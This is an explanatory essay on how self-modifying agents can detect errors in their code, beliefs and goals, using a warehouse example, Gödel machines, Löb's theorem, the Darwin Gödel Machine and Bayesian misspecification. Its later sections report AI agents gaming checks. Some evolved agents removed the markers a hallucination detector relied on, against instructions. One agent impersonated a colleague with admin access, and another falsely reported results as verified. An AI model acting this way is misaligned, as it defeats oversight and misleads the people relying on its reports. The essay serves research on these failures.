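# Can a self-modifying agent detect errors in its goals, and does moral error differ from factual error?

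## What can be wrong with an agent that rewrites itself

A self-modifying agent is a system that pursues goals and can change its own program, learning rule, beliefs, or goals. People do some of this slowly, through study and habit, while a computer program can do it directly by editing the files it runs on. Such an agent can repair its own mistakes if it can find them, which is often the hard part. Software engineering and decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, both have methods for finding mistakes. Moral philosophy is relevant because some mistakes may lie in the goals. Long before computers existed, philosophers argued about whether someone who values the wrong things has a fact wrong, has chosen poor means, or has made some other kind of mistake.

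In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked for arguments about the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. One commenter described a builder who, when asked what goals a machine should have, shrugs and says that it can work out the right ones once it has made itself smart. Someone else asked how that differed from saying the same about the machine's beliefs. One answer was that "smart" already implies having true beliefs but does not imply having the right goals, to which the response was that it does not rule them out either. A more useful reply held that the builder's answer is equally empty for goals and beliefs, and that both cases differ from a design in which the machine gets accurate beliefs by running a well-understood method on its observations. People can say roughly what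 such a method looks like for beliefs, but it is much less clear whether there is one for goals. The commenter who insisted that moral beliefs need very different methods of investigation did not name any.

### What an error is

An error is a mismatch between a thing and some standard for it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) used this idea to define terms for computer systems in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and its specification describes that function. An error is a deviation from the correct state, a fault is the cause of an error, and a failure occurs when the system's service to its users departs from what it should be. Many errors never cause a failure, and a fault that has not yet caused an error is called dormant.

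Under these definitions, a system can fail by departing from its specification or by correctly following a specification that describes the function badly. Checking the system against its specification detects only the first kind of failure. To detect the second, someone has to compare the specification with what people originally wanted.

Detecting an error requires a standard, access to the thing being judged, and a comparison of that thing with the standard. An inspector who has a machine's full specification but cannot open the machine lacks access, and an inspector who has both the specification and an open machine will find no errors without comparing them. A self-modifying agent has unusually good access because it can read its own code, but this does not give it a standard.

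Finding a mismatch also does not settle which side to change. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". A belief is like the detective's list and should change to match the world. A goal is like the shopper's list, so a world that does not match it is normally a reason to change the world, not a sign that the goal is mistaken.

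### Goals, means and utility

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it expects doing so to serve a final goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* gives the example of plastic, which people make because it is useful, not because they love making it. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* lists "terminal value", "intrinsic value" and the older "supergoal" as other names for a final goal.

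The formal version needs only a few parts, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, set them out with a medical case. A man's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or not. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers: here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The agent also has a probability for each outcome given each action. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the outcomes, of probability times utility:

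EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The agent picks the action with the higher score, so it gives the drug.

If the man instead believes, wrongly, that penicillin causes pneumonia and that withholding it is the cure, the probabilities swap and withholding the drug scores 0.9. He no longer wants to give her penicillin, but his utility function is unchanged and still assigns 1 to her living. Instrumental goals depend on beliefs, so correcting the belief corrects the goal. They are also only shortcuts. As Yudkowsky points out, someone who wants to drive to a shop wants to get into the car, but will not tear off the door with a steam shovel to do it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects any intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely in light of new information,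 but does not expect the same of final goals. In the formula, final goals are part of U, which new information about penicillin does not change.

### A warehouse agent with five faults

In this example, an agent directs the robots in a warehouse. Its designer has told it to maximise the number of parcels shelved per hour, and it can edit its own program, including the lines that store this goal. It has beliefs in the thin sense that its plans depend on estimates it stores. Five things are wrong with this agent.

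Suppose an agent directs warehouse robots, and a loop in its program that should run through every shelf in an aisle stops one step early, so the robots never visit the last shelf. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the loop is the fault, the task list with a shelf missing is the error, and the failure comes when a parcel bound for that shelf is left on the floor. The agent needs the program's specification to identify the bug. A commenter in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* observed that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to tell in advance whether something is a bug or a different programmer's intention. The code would be identical if a programmer had skipped the last shelf on purpose because it stands under a leaking pipe.

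This difficulty has a formal counterpart. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong notes that any agent making a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function. For the warehouse agent, one such function assigns a high value to an empty last shelf, and by that function the loop is perfect. A standard inferred from the agent's behaviour therefore can't be used to show that the behaviour is wrong.

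The second fault is in how the agent learns. It estimates how long each aisle takes from reports that the robots send after each trip, but its update rule discards any report that arrives after the hour has closed. Robots stuck in crowded aisles report late, so the agent learns mostly from quick trips, and its estimates are too low where the delays are worst. The code implements this rule correctly, so a check for bugs finds nothing, and some of the estimates may even be right by luck. To expose the fault, one has to compare the estimates with the robots' actual times over many hours and check whether a rule that kept the late reports would have come closer.

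The agent can also hold a false belief. Suppose it believes that a shelf can bear 400 kilograms when the shelf can bear only 250. The standard for this belief is the shelf itself, and a load test would settle the matter. The error is not in the agent's goal, and it need not be in the update rule, since a flawless rule can take in a misprinted label. Carlsmith (2022) makes the same distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where a system trying to make money on the stock market loses it because it was wrong about a price. He attributes the loss to the system's competence in pursuing its objectives, not to the objectives themselves.

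The robots also take a long route past the loading dock, when a cross-aisle would save them forty metres. Suppose the cross-aisle is on the agent's map, so none of its beliefs is false, but its planner stops at the first route that works. The route is then an error when measured against the agent's own goal and a better route that it could have chosen just as easily. If there were no better route, taking the long one would not be an error.

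Finally, the goal itself can be wrong. This agent's goal leaves out damage and injury, so a crushed parcel on a shelf counts as much as an intact one, and a worker's injury matters only if it slows the shelving. The agent might still avoid people because an accident closes an aisle for twenty minutes, but avoiding them is only an instrumental goal, which weakens if the closures get shorter. If the agent shelves 130 parcels an hour by driving fast, even with the closures, and 118 by driving carefully, then fast driving is better by the stored goal. An agent that checks its conduct against that goal will find nothing wrong. Exposing the fault requires a standard that comes from somewhere other than the goal.

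### Misspecified goals and morally wrong goals

That standard could be either what the designer meant or what is morally right. The two are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same judgment.

A goal is misspecified when it differs from what its designer meant. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes this as a gap between instructions and intentions. King Midas was granted his literal wish that everything he touched turn to gold. A program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. But Gabriel does not think closing the gap would be enough, because a person can also intend something harmful or unethical. He therefore splits the problem into a technical part, how to get values into a machine reliably, and a normative part, which values to put there.

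A goal can be misspecified or immoral without being both. Suppose the warehouse designer wanted customers' returns shelved along with new stock, but wrote a goal that counts only new stock, so returns pile up by the door. The goal is misspecified but hardly immoral. Now suppose the designer wanted to work the night staff to exhaustion. A goal that captured this intention would be immoral but correctly specified. If the designer botched the instruction so that the robots kept out of the staff's way, the goal would be misspecified, but the warehouse would be better than the one the designer intended.

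Suppose instead that the designer did think about injuries, worked out that compensation costs less than slower driving, and left injuries out of the goal on purpose. The goal is then exactly what the designer meant, so the agent passes every test against the designer's intention, even though people get hurt for the sake of twelve parcels an hour.

These defects need to be distinguished because different evidence bears on each. One can often find out whether a goal is misspecified by asking the designer. But Carlsmith points out that designers' intentions may not cover every situation, so there may be no answer to whether they meant a robot to react in a particular way to an asteroid impact. Even a complete answer from the designer cannot show that the goal is morally acceptable.

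Some agents are designed so that a mistake about what to pursue is a factual mistake. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants, and he treats working out which thing is right as a separate problem. By this definition, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned but mistaken. For an agent whose final goal was to do what the designer wants, "parcels per hour" would be a guess about what the designer wants, and leaving out injury would be a false belief. The warehouse agent's final goal is parcels per hour itself, so it has no further goal against which that number could turn out to be a bad guess. Christiano also allows that an aligned AI can make moral errors.

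Common training methods do not keep the two standards separate either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises the method for treating a deep moral commitment and a passing preference alike. Raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, had to consider whether each answer was helpful, honest and harmless, and the training then reduced their judgements to a single reward signal. An agent with only that signal could not tell whether a low score meant it had annoyed someone or wronged them.

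### Factual, efficiency and moral error

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, write that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be "misinformed, irrational, or unethical". These correspond fairly well to three kinds of error. A factual error is a false belief, such as the one about the 400-kilogram shelf. An efficiency error, such as taking the route by the loading dock, is a choice of means that serves the agent's own goals worse than an available alternative. The bug and the update rule are defects in the agent's machinery that do harm mostly by producing false beliefs and poor choices.

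A moral error is being wrong about what is good or right, or valuing what one should not. This definition leaves open whether moral error is distinct from factual error. Many moral disputes turn out to be about facts. In Yudkowsky's example, two people who both want less crime argue over banning guns because they disagree about whether a ban would reduce it. If one of them is wrong, they are making a factual error about crime rates.

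The designer who left out injuries on purpose is a harder case. Suppose the designer knows the accident figures and what a crushed hand does to someone's life, wants speed more than anything else, and chooses the best means to it. David Hume thought a passion was unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or picks means that will not work, so he would find nothing unreasonable here. Some philosophers would say that the designer has still missed the fact that the injuries matter. Others would say that the designer has every fact and cares about the wrong thing.

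## Finding errors in code by proof and by test

The loop that skips the last shelf looks like the easiest of the warehouse agent's faults to fix, since the agent can read the loop and rewrite it. But the agent needs some reason to think a rewritten loop would be better. It could try to prove this from a description of its program and its surroundings, or it could run the new version and count the parcels.

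### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) relies entirely on proof. It describes a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to construct formal statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software that run side by side. One is a problem solver, possibly a poor one, that reads inputs and chooses outputs. The other searches for proofs. The machine runs for T time steps and may receive a reward at each of them. Its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then on:

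u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is everything in the machine's memory, including its program, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward, and E is the expected value. Schmidhuber allows any other formally specified utility function, such as one based on the worst case instead of the average.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. Some describe how each hardware operation changes the memory. Others specify the resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, the program's initial state, and the utility function. The rest are ordinary axioms of arithmetic and probability. Schmidhuber points out that some programs can print their own code, so a program can contain a full description of itself.

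The searcher builds proofs from these axioms by running many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A proof technique can add a line to a proof only by copying in an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something it has just read from memory, so it can't add an invalid step. The searcher works in rounds and limits how many steps each technique gets per round, so a technique that never finishes can't hold up the others. The limit is proportional to the technique's starting probability, which is higher for shorter techniques, and it doubles each round. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in the third round, two in the fourth and 128 in the tenth.

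While it writes a proof, a technique can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software. The machine adopts the candidate only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the old program at time t)

If time t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t, then transfers control to the new program, which can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. The proof does not require the exact value of either utility. If a change would double the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make, it may be easy to prove the change worthwhile without knowing the total reward the machine will collect.

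The target theorem mentions only one replacement, but it also accounts for later ones. Keeping the old program means continuing the search, so the utility of keeping it includes any better replacement the search would find later. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore also proves that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent.

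### Optimal for a given utility function

With this design, the warehouse agent does not need to tell a bug from a programmer's intention. Suppose its utility is the number of parcels shelved per hour, and its axioms describe an aisle with twelve shelves and parcels bound for all of them. The agent may then be able to prove that a loop reaching the twelfth shelf would raise its utility, so the utility function serves as the specification for the loop. But if the programmer skipped that shelf because of a leaking pipe, the agent will still send robots there and count soaked parcels the same as dry ones.

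The proof is also only as good as the axioms. If they included the false belief about the 400-kilogram shelf, the machine could validly prove that it should overload the shelf. Schmidhuber states his optimality theorem for a given utility function and a given set of axioms. In one of his examples, the environment gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It can also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one.

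The machine will also miss some improvements. Gödel's work implies that any consistent formal system of this kind that is strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and some of those may be about useful rewrites. Other rewrites will have proofs too long for the machine's memory or lifetime. Schmidhuber is untroubled because he thinks humans cannot do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. That is hard to accept, since programmers constantly improve software by trying a change and seeing whether it works.

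### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when the new program will itself make decisions by finding proofs. To approve such a successor, an agent needs some assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits this kind of assurance.

Let T be a formal system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". Since one can encode proofs as numbers, T can express □φ and reason about it. Löb's theorem is:

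If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts this for every φ. But T can prove the formula only when T can also prove φ. If T could prove it for all statements, including 0 = 1, T would prove 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. We can construct L by Gödel's method so that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

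1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can also prove that it has proved this. Since whatever follows from provable statements by a simple inference is provable too, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T proves □L → □□L, because T can verify that a given proof is a proof.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves □L → □φ.
5. Together with the supposition, this gives □L → φ.
6. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
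7. T can therefore prove □L as well, and with step 5 it proves φ.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies the theorem to agents that build other agents. It calls an agent "tiling" if the agent will approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. An agent that rewrites itself is also building another agent, since the new version is its successor.

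Call an action safe if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. Suppose the successor's code lets it take an action only after it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. The original agent, which also reasons in T, can read this code and prove:

For every action x, if the successor takes x, then □Safe(x).

What it needs before it can approve the successor is:

For every action x, if the successor takes x, then Safe(x).

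To get from the first statement to the second, the agent would use □Safe(x) → Safe(x). By Löb's theorem, it can prove this implication only for actions it can already prove safe. It could check the successor's possible actions one at a time, but then it would have to work out in advance whatever the successor might do, which leaves little point in building a cleverer one.

The successor may be perfectly sound. It uses the same axioms and rules of inference as the original agent, so if the original's proofs are sound, the successor's are too. But the agent cannot prove this within T, even about an exact copy of itself. A method meant to detect faulty successors therefore also fails to approve sound ones.

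Schmidhuber holds that a proof of the target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, because the claim concerns what follows once the machine has such a proof. But when the value of a new proof searcher depends on its future proofs being right, Löb's theorem makes the required proof much harder to find.

### Ways round the obstacle

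The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker formal system. The original agent reasons in a system that adds to T the assumption that T's proofs are sound, and the successor reasons in T alone. The original can then accept whatever the successor proves. The successor has to do the same for its own successor, though, so each generation has fewer soundness assumptions than the one before. Logicians can define infinitely long hierarchies of such systems, but every descent through one ends after finitely many steps. Each generation can also prove less than the one before it, which is a drawback for an agent that rewrites itself to improve.

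Another idea is to let proofs about proofs count by loosening the test for approving an action. The agent could require only that an action be *acceptable*, meaning that it is safe or that T proves it is acceptable. But this definition guarantees that any action T proves acceptable is acceptable, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable, however harmful.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the obstacle without weakening the successor. The first uses an endless sequence of systems T0, T1, T2, ..., each of which accepts the proofs of the next. Without some restriction, T0 can prove that all its own proofs carry over to T1, so it accepts its own proofs and becomes inconsistent. The repair lets each Tn accept the next system's proofs only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. T0 can check this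 condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all of them, so it can no longer prove that all its proofs carry over to T1.

The repaired sequence is consistent if ZF is. If T0 contained a contradiction, one could turn it into a proof that ZF is consistent, in a system too weak to prove this. But T0 also proves that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every number, and from this it proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. Every agent in the sequence therefore believes that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false.

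Their second construction adds a symbol k for a whole number about which the system knows nothing. If k is greater than zero, the agent may accept a proof of φ, but must replace k with k − 1 in what it accepts. When the successor proves an action safe for k steps, the original agent concludes that the action is safe for at least k − 1. Someone outside the system can see that k may be as large as one likes, so it need never reach zero. It is much less clear what k could mean to an agent that is supposed to believe these axioms.

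An agent can also give up on certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Such an agent approves a successor because it expects the successor to do well, so it may sometimes approve a bad one.

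### The Darwin Gödel Machine

If a change only has to be likely to help, testing can provide the evidence. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-modifying system that tests its changes instead of proving that they will help. They consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another. A stronger theorem prover would not solve this problem, because nobody has axioms that predict how a language model will use a new tool.

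Each agent in the system is a Python program built around a language model. The program supplies the model's instructions and tools and organises its work. Only the program changes, not the model. The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, and it could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The choice favours agents that score well and have few children so far. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the weight of each agent as

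σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of test tasks that the agent solved, c is its number of children, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Among agents without children, one that solved half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 and one that solved a fifth has a weight of about 0.05. The weaker agent is thus about a tenth as likely to become a parent, but its chance never falls to zero.

The system then usually picks at random one of the tasks the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of the failed attempt, including the results of tests the parent could not see. It then proposes an improvement, which it is instructed to keep general rather than specific to that task. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.

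The child first attempts ten tasks. If it does well enough, it gets about 50 more. On one of the two sets of tasks, the strongest agents go on to 200. A child that still works and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The system cannot change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems in real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Useful changes included an editing tool that could replace a single passage and a procedure that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

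The improvement carried over to tasks not used in the search. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. When the researchers replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agents had become better at programming, but these scores do not show whether the system had understood its failures.

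### Did the edits repair the failures that prompted them?

Rong He used the system's public logs to test whether it improves the way a careful programmer would, by finding the cause of a failure and removing it. The system picks at random which failed task prompts each edit, so it is simple to calculate what chance alone would produce. Suppose a parent failed 24 tasks and its child can now do three of them. If the edit had nothing to do with the failure that prompted it, that task has a 3 in 24 chance of being among the three. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked a similar question in 1943, when they tested whether mutations in bacteria respond to the conditions that later select for them.

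The logs contained 145 edits for which He could make the comparison. By chance alone, about 16.4 of them should have repaired the failure that prompted them, but only 12 did. Children could do 8.3% of the tasks that had prompted the edits and 11.6% of their parents' other failed tasks. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that seeing a failure made the edits worse. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points, but it could have missed a small one.

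The proposals were often generic. In one run, three different failures from two software projects all led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. This was sensible advice for an agent with such a crude editing tool, but someone could have given it without reading any of the three records. Zhang and colleagues did ask for general proposals, which might seem to make the test unfair. According to He, though, an edit that removes the cause of a failure should still repair that failure more often than it repairs other failures, unless they all have the same cause. If they do, the edit repairs them all equally often and the test finds no difference, so the result does not show that the feedback was useless.

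He also ran controlled experiments in which the model doing the editing saw the failed question and the correct answer. In the first, the small open model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions by following short written instructions, then revised those instructions after seeing one of its failures. The revised instructions led to a correct answer on that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the other failed questions, so here the edits clearly did respond to the failure.

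The revisions also lowered overall scores by 19 percentage points on average, and only 4 of the 27 revised versions beat the original. Many had dropped or changed a line that kept the reasoning short and set the answer's format, so the model ran out of space or gave its answer in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. More lenient scoring recovered about half the loss. An agent can repair the error it was looking at and still perform worse overall, so He recommends measuring repairs and overall performance separately.

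Another version of the experiment included faulty rules in the instructions. One required the model to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten. Another required it to write counts in words, which was wrong because the expected answers were numerals. With these rules in place, revisions raised the overall score by 5.4 points on average, since removing one bad rule could correct many answers at once.

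The model wrote 18 diagnoses of failures caused by the faulty rules, and in none of them did it describe a rule as mistaken. In five of the six diagnoses involving the rounding rule, it blamed itself for applying the rule where nobody had asked for rounding. It then restricted the rule, which solved the problem. In 6 of the 12 diagnoses involving the rule about writing counts in words, the model said it had failed to follow the rule. It had actually followed the rule by answering "five", but the expected answer was "5". None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two of them made the wording of the faulty rule firmer.

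In those six cases the model detected a mismatch between the rule and its own answer, but it changed the answer when it should have changed the rule. He had told the model to keep the rules about answer format, which may have encouraged this, but when he lifted that restriction, only 1 of 11 revisions fixed the problem.

A second study compared different kinds of feedback on the same failure. Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to repair a failure when it had seen that failure than when it had seen another of the same category. For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. The study then tested an agent that wrote short programs to query a shop's database, with bugs planted in its code. One bug made it read only the first page of a customer's orders, much as the warehouse loop stops before the last shelf. Seeing a similar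 failure helped this agent as much as seeing the failure itself, because the same bugs caused both. Seeing a failure on a different kind of question helped much less.

### Improvement without diagnosis

Small models can therefore aim a repair at a particular failure under favourable conditions, but He found no sign of this in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score still rose from 20% to 50%. In its main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain from parent to child was about one percentage point, but individual edits varied widely around that average.

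That range may be all the system needed. He simulated the SWE-bench runs with edits whose average effect was zero, keeping the spread of effects, the measurement noise and the share of working children that he had found in the logs. The simulated system chose parents by the same rules as the real one. He also simulated two variants that Zhang and colleagues had run for comparison. In one, the first agent did all the editing. The other had no archive, so each working child replaced its parent.

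| SWE-bench run | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The explanation is the same as for natural selection. Suppose an agent that solves 20% of its tasks has ten children, some better and some worse by luck, and the best of them solves 28%. Children inherit most of such a difference, so if this child becomes a parent, its own children will vary around a level higher than 20%. The system keeps favouring high scorers as parents, so lucky changes accumulate. Without an archive, the next edit starts from the latest working version whether it is better or worse, so lucky and unlucky changes roughly cancel out.

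He took the simulation's figures from the same runs it reproduces, so it shows that selection among undirected edits would have been enough to produce their results, not that it was the actual cause. But it shows that a population can improve without any edit being based on a diagnosed error, because agents can be selected by their test scores without identifying why some do better.

Self-modification did make one difference that He could measure, which was how often an edit produced a working child. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts did so when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. The first agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the other agents grew less like it. Better agents did not make edits that raised the score by more. Self-editing seems to have helped by producing more candidates for selection.

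Later work has concentrated on how to select the agent to modify next. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that guides its search by the performance of a clade, which is an agent and its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can be a good parent if its descendants do well. Clade performance measures more directly than the agent's own score whether a change helps later changes, while a Gödel machine would have to prove in advance that the change helps.

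A system that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that raise the score for the wrong reason. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in which the language model made up test runs with passing results. The agent's program inserted markers whenever it really used a tool, and a hidden function checked for invented results by looking for those markers in text the model had written itself. One line of agents reduced the fault by getting better at recognising invented results, and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score after two edits by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checking function then found nothing, and the model could go on inventing results.

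## Correcting beliefs and the rules that form them

To correct its false belief that a shelf can bear 400 kilograms, the warehouse agent has to predict something about the shelf, observe what happens, and change the belief if the prediction was poor. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. Repairing the agent's code would not correct this belief.

### Updating a belief about a shelf

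Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses: the shelf can bear the 400 kilograms marked on its label, or it can bear only 250. Labels are usually right, so the agent starts with prior probabilities of 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The robots put 240 kilograms on the shelf, and a sensor detects whether it sags. Under this load, a 400-kilogram shelf would sag 10% of the time and a 250-kilogram shelf 80% of the time. The agent therefore predicts a sag with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.135.

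The sensor reports a sag. Information theory measures the surprise of an observation as −log₂ of its predicted probability, which gives 2.9 bits for the sag and would have given 0.2 bits for no sag. To find out which belief should change, the agent compares how well each hypothesis predicted the sag:

P(250 | sag) = P(sag | 250) × P(250) / P(sag) = 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

The probability of a weak shelf has risen from 5% to 30%. A second sag would raise it to 77% and a third to 96%, as long as each is independent evidence and not a repeated error from the same stuck sensor. Surprise alone would not have raised the probability. If a sag had been 10% likely under both hypotheses, it would have been even more surprising, but the agent's belief would not have changed.

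A bad prior usually does only temporary harm. Even if the agent trusted labels so much that it gave the weak shelf one chance in a million, seven sags would bring the odds to about two to one in favour of the weak shelf. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that a prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but that a wrong model is more troublesome.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

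But no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so the probability stays at zero however often the shelf sags. Few designers would set a prior to zero on purpose, but leaving a hypothesis out has the same effect.

Suppose the agent considers only two capacities for the shelf, 400 and 350 kilograms, and thinks them equally likely. A 350-kilogram shelf would sag under the test load 20% of the time. The real shelf can hold only 250 kilograms, and it sags in eight of ten loadings. Each sag doubles the odds in favour of 350, and each loading without a sag lowers them only slightly, so the agent ends up more than 99% sure of 350. Although it applied Bayes' rule correctly all ten times, it will now overload the shelf by putting 300 kilograms on it.

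Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general version of this in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. When the prior excludes the truth, the probability gathers around the allowed hypotheses closest to the truth. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log of the ratio between an observation's true probability and the probability the hypothesis gives it. Even the closest hypothesis may be far from the truth. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that excluding the truth can have anything from no effect to a profound effect on the quantity one cares about.

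The agent may not settle on one answer. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which an agent comparing two equally bad hypotheses can, by chance, become strongly convinced that one is better. It also describes an earlier result about a model with infinitely many dimensions, in which most of the probability stays on bad hypotheses forever, though not always on the same ones.

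Checking a model's predictions against the data can reveal the problem. If the shelf really bore 350 kilograms, about two sags in ten loadings would be normal, and eight or more would happen roughly once in 13,000 sets of ten. Gelman and Shalizi recommend such checks and call them non-Bayesian. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so it cannot reveal that all of them are bad. The check can, but a better hypothesis, such as that the shelf bears 250 kilograms or that it is rusting under the leaking pipe, has to come from elsewhere.

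### Evidence that agents leave unused

Even a complete set of hypotheses does not help if the agent leaves the observation out of its calculation. Agents built on language models mostly do not calculate probabilities like these. Much of what they act on is text, such as plans and notes, which the model rereads at each step, so a false sentence in a plan can remain there for a long time.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although two of its observations showed what had gone wrong.

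To see how errors like this persist, they examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In all but seven of the runs, the agents were trying to answer questions from two public benchmarks. A separate instance of the language model Claude read the whole record of each run and filled in a form with 38 fields, following a written protocol. The form covered where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it before the run failed, and what the agents did about it.

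In 68 of the runs (72%), the record already contained evidence against the error, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify some distances noted that they were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified.

Agents responded to some problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the mistaken state, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent fell into the same loop in a different form. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

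No human checked a sample of these annotations. The annotated runs were also all failures, and a run in which agents noticed the evidence and recovered would probably have succeeded. The figures therefore describe how failures happen, not how often agents ignore evidence in general.

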